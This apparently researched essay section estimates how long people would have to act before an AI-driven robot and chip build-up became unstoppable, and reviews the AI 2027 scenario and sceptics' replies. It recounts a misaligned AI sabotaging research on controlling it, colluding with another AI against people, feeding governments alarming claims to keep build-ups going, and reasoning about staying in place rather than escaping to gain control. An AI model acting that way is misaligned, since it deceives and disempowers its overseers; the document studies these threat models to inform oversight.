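Suppose people notice the industry when it makes a share s₁ of the world's output, and it becomes too strong to stop at a share s₂. If its share doubles every T years, the warning time W is

W = T × log₂(s₂ / s₁)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two shares. Going from 0.1 to 10 per cent is a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, roughly the rate Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, people would have 6.6 years of warning. At two doublings a year they would have 3.3 years, and at one every two weeks about three months.

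The 0.1 and 10 per cent shares are only illustrations. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so 0.1 per cent of it is about $100 billion, enough to buy a million robots at $100,000 each. The decisive share could be well below 10 per cent, since all the world's armed forces cost only about 2.5 per cent of output. If an industry that made mostly weapons became unstoppable at 2.5 per cent, people would lose two of the 6.6 doublings of warning.

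The share at which people become alarmed matters just as much, and it may be far above the share at which they first notice.

| Share at which people become alarmed | Doublings left before 10% | One doubling a year | Two a year | One every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 3 months |
| 1% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 7 weeks |
| 5% | 1 | 1 year | 6 months | 2 weeks |

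If people recognise the build-up when construction starts, their warning also includes the time before the first plant produces anything. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, that adds six months to more than two years for a robot factory, depending on the country. A chip fab would add more time.

Other adjustments shorten the warning. If growth speeds up, as in the earlier example, where the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the 6.6 doublings take 4.7 years instead of 6.6. An industry can also skip doublings by buying existing factories. If it started at 0.1 per cent and bought plants that raised its share to 1 per cent, it would skip half of the 6.6 doublings in a single round of purchases. People also need time to decide what to do. A treaty that took two years to negotiate could be completed within a 6.6-year warning, but not within a three-month one.

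### Physical signs of a build-up

The first sign of a build-up would probably be orders for lithography machines, turbines and transformers, which have long lead times. Construction and requests for power connections would come next, and large numbers of robots would appear only after factories had started making them.

A large robot industry would be hard to hide. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them. At six per robot, it would also take 60 million planetary gearboxes a year, 20 times current world production. Gearbox makers would see those orders, and have to expand their own plants, well before most of the robots existed.

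It would be harder to tell what the activity was for. A dangerous project could easily have gone unnoticed among the speculative requests in the Texas grid queue. Shipments of humanoid robots are a poor guide while most buyers want them for research or show. Denain and Rivière consider four-legged robots a more reliable one because buyers already use them for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a company expanding into the physical world would also want mining robots, autonomous vehicles and machine tools, so anyone who counted only humanoids would miss much of the build-up.

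The next table shows the times the formula gives for four possibilities. They are based on three assumptions: people recognise the build-up when construction starts, the first plants bring its share to 0.1 per cent, and the build-up becomes decisive when its share reaches 10 per cent.

| Case | Likely signs | Time to act | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard floor holds | Orders for chipmaking tools, then fab construction, power connections and much later robot output | About 11–21 years | Legislatures, regulators, treaty negotiators, and the few countries that make the tools |
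| Lags are shorter but real | Converted car plants, orders for gearboxes and machine tools, new power stations, fast growth in robot output | About 4–7 years | Governments that host the plants, and suppliers of scarce parts |
| The build-up bypasses new factories | Unusual laboratory work and purchases of materials, then sudden growth | About 3 months, plus any development time that outsiders could observe | The developer, and governments with emergency powers and a plan |
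| Takeover comes before any industrial build-up | No physical signs; test results and AI behaviour inside the company | None from physical signs; perhaps weeks to years from signs inside the company | The developer's staff and directors, and officials or auditors with access |

The times for a hard floor come from the growth model described earlier. With a four-year construction lag, output doubled every 1 to 2.6 years, depending on how productive the machines were. The 6.6 doublings take 7 to 17 years, and building the first plants adds another four, for a total of 11 to 21 years. The warning could therefore be much shorter than two decades, even if nobody could build a fab in less than four years.

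The estimate for shorter but real lags assumes one or two doublings a year and a first plant within six to nine months. Wartime production has grown about that fast. Denain and Rivière find that American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold before. At the wartime rate, output doubles every eight months, and 6.6 doublings take about four and a half years. Those factories had human workers and managers, so this rate doesn't depend on assumptions about robots.

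### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known detailed story of such a build-up. In the more pessimistic of its two endings, an American company builds a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government, and a Chinese system with different goals secretly agrees to cooperate with it against people.

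In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones for new factories, where the AI plans production and directs human workers, and the governments waive most rules. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. In 2029 the zones spread around the world. By mid-2030 the AI no longer needs people, and it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

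The speed of this build-up is at the optimistic end of published estimates. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, so in one year the zones pass the rate that Denain and Rivière think ordinary managers could plausibly reach in three. The scenario counts robots of all kinds, which makes its figure easier to reach. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland say factories in the story convert about five times as fast as in the Second World War, a guess they call reasonable but very uncertain. At that pace, Ford's Willow Run plant would have gone from its dedication to nearly a bomber an hour in under seven months instead of 33.

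AI Futures Project estimates that an independent robot economy would take about a year to double, partly because a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year, and the plant itself weighs well under a million tonnes by the notes' estimate. But the steel and many of the parts come from other plants and mines, which a robot economy would also have to copy, so the comparison probably overstates how fast it would reproduce.

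A one-year doubling time also can't explain how large the zones grow by early 2030. Going from 0.1 to 10 per cent of output in two years requires doubling about every three and a half months. In the scenario, most of the extra growth comes from the zones buying goods and equipment from the human economy, an effect the notes describe as huge early on. The short warning in the scenario therefore depends partly on people selling the AI what it needs.

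### Why a visible build-up might not cause alarm

Everyone in *AI 2027* can see the factories, but few people think of them as a threat. Investors make fortunes, workers who lost their jobs find very well-paid ones in the zones, and tax revenue pays for generous benefits. Those who still warn about AI have predicted several disasters that didn't happen, so the public laughs at them and trusts the AI more with each week that nothing goes wrong.

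Military rivalry gives each government another reason to continue. The American AI tells the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. A general who saw robot output double would conclude that the programme was working. Kokotajlo expects real governments to feel the same pressure.

*AI 2027* is fiction, so it can illustrate complacency but can't show how likely complacency is. The Texas pause supports the other side, because it suggests that ordinary complaints about bills and water could slow a build-up even if nobody recognised it as dangerous. Such complaints would have less effect in a zone that a government had exempted from the usual rules for military reasons.

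Fast growth is also a poor warning sign because it could happen in a safe future too. In 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year under this plan, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work. Someone who watched only factories and output could not easily tell this future from the one that ends in a takeover. They would also need to know what goals the AI systems had and whether people could still overrule them.

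### When control is lost in the scenario

In *AI 2027*, the factories come too late to serve as a warning. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, and the robot build-up does not start until 2028.

People then live for about two and a half more years. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains why in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. The AI has little to gain by hurrying, because it is already in control and wants to be extremely sure that its industry can survive without people. He says the authors don't feel strongly about the exact length of the wait. The scenario illustrates the previous section's point that slow factories can delay deaths without delaying the loss of control.

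The useful signs in the scenario all come from inside the company. Staff notice that the AI seems to be sabotaging research on how to control it, someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. That happens in October 2027, which leaves the public about two months. Lifland doubts that the AI would give a more dramatic sign by escaping from the company's computers. It would have fewer chips and a greater risk of discovery if it escaped, and it could expect the company and then the government to hand it more and more decisions if it stayed.

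### How the authors have revised their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have since moved most of their dates back. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at practically all mental work went from 2028 to 2030, though Kokotajlo still gives it about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's medians are 2035 for that milestone and 2036 for superintelligence. The year each man considers single most likely has moved much less and is still around 2028 or 2029.

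The interview came out in August 2026, but they recorded it before *AI 2040* was finished. Lifland said that recent progress might bring his dates forward a little. AI Futures Project published another update in April, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which suggests that some of the dates have moved forward again.

A later date gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't lengthen the warning once the process starts. That depends more on the time between AI that fully automates coding and superintelligence, which is about a year in the scenario. Lifland's median is now two years, and he thinks there is about a one in five chance that it takes more than ten. In ten years, companies could build several generations of chip plants and robot factories, so physical signs might well appear before superintelligence. If it took only one or two years, a chip plant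 begun at the start would probably still be under construction when superintelligence arrived.

### Software, chips and factories

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and William MacAskill give a more general reason to expect AI capability to advance before physical signs appear. They describe three feedback loops in which AI could improve AI, by writing better software, designing better chips, or running the factories and robots that make more chips. They expect AI to automate these tasks in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data to train on.

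The delays follow the same order. A developer needs about three months to train a new leading model, and less to fine-tune an existing one. Putting a better chip design into production takes many months, and building a new fab takes years. VerWey gives an average of 918 days for American fabs of the 2010s. In that time, a developer could train ten models one after another, using each to help train the next.

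| Feedback at work | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up | Countries most likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About 3 months per model | About 50% | The United States |
| Software and chip design | Many months | About 75% | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Years | About 90% | More likely to include China and the Gulf states |

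These are the chances that AI progress would keep getting faster once AI did all the work in question. Forethought calls them very rough, and they don't account for regulation or conflict.

The differences in the last column affect who could respond. If chip production were part of the process, many countries could see it happening and refuse to supply it. An explosion in software alone might happen inside one American company, on chips it already owned, and even the US government might learn of it late.

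Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a company fully automated its AI research, it would be unacceptable for the public to find out only six months later. At three months per model, that delay would put the public two generations behind. He wants AI companies to be more open about what they have built, and governments to develop devices that can check where AI chips are and what they are doing. These checks would work before any build-up, when there are no new factories to watch.

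### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics answer that software alone can't change much. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes their position in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. They expect a shortage of computing power to slow progress in AI, and factory construction and regulation to slow its effects on the economy. If both limits hold, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip plants, and uses the extra chips to get a little smarter again. This process takes decades, and people can watch it happen.

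*AI 2027* mainly rejects the limit on AI progress. Alexander points out that about half of all AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so smarter researchers could get further with the same chips. *AI 2027* accepts that factories take time, which is why its robot economy comes after superintelligence.

The sceptics have a reasonable case about software too. Forethought estimates only an even chance that software progress would speed up by itself. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain in effective computing power, which counts better software as extra chips. Further progress would then have to wait for new chips, and people would have time to respond if they still controlled the AI that the explosion had produced.

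Hardware would also limit what a very capable AI could do. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* accepts that without robots the intelligence explosion fizzles out once extra thinking is no longer useful. Its example is a world where everyone already has 100 PhDs checking every small decision, so another chip would earn less than it cost to make.

That limit applies to the value of more thinking in the economy as a whole. A company that reached it first would still have an enormous advantage. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which one company gains 10 or 100 times the intellectual power of today's scientific community while daily life looks much the same. The company's AI could use that advantage in hacking, persuasion or military planning without waiting for a factory.

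80,000 Hours reports that people who expect change over 5 to 20 years worry most about a different danger, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little as AI takes over more of the work and the decisions. Slow factory growth would give people years of visible signs, but there might be no single moment when the danger became obvious. A legislature could watch the automated share of output rise for ten years and approve each new plant because the last one had done no harm.
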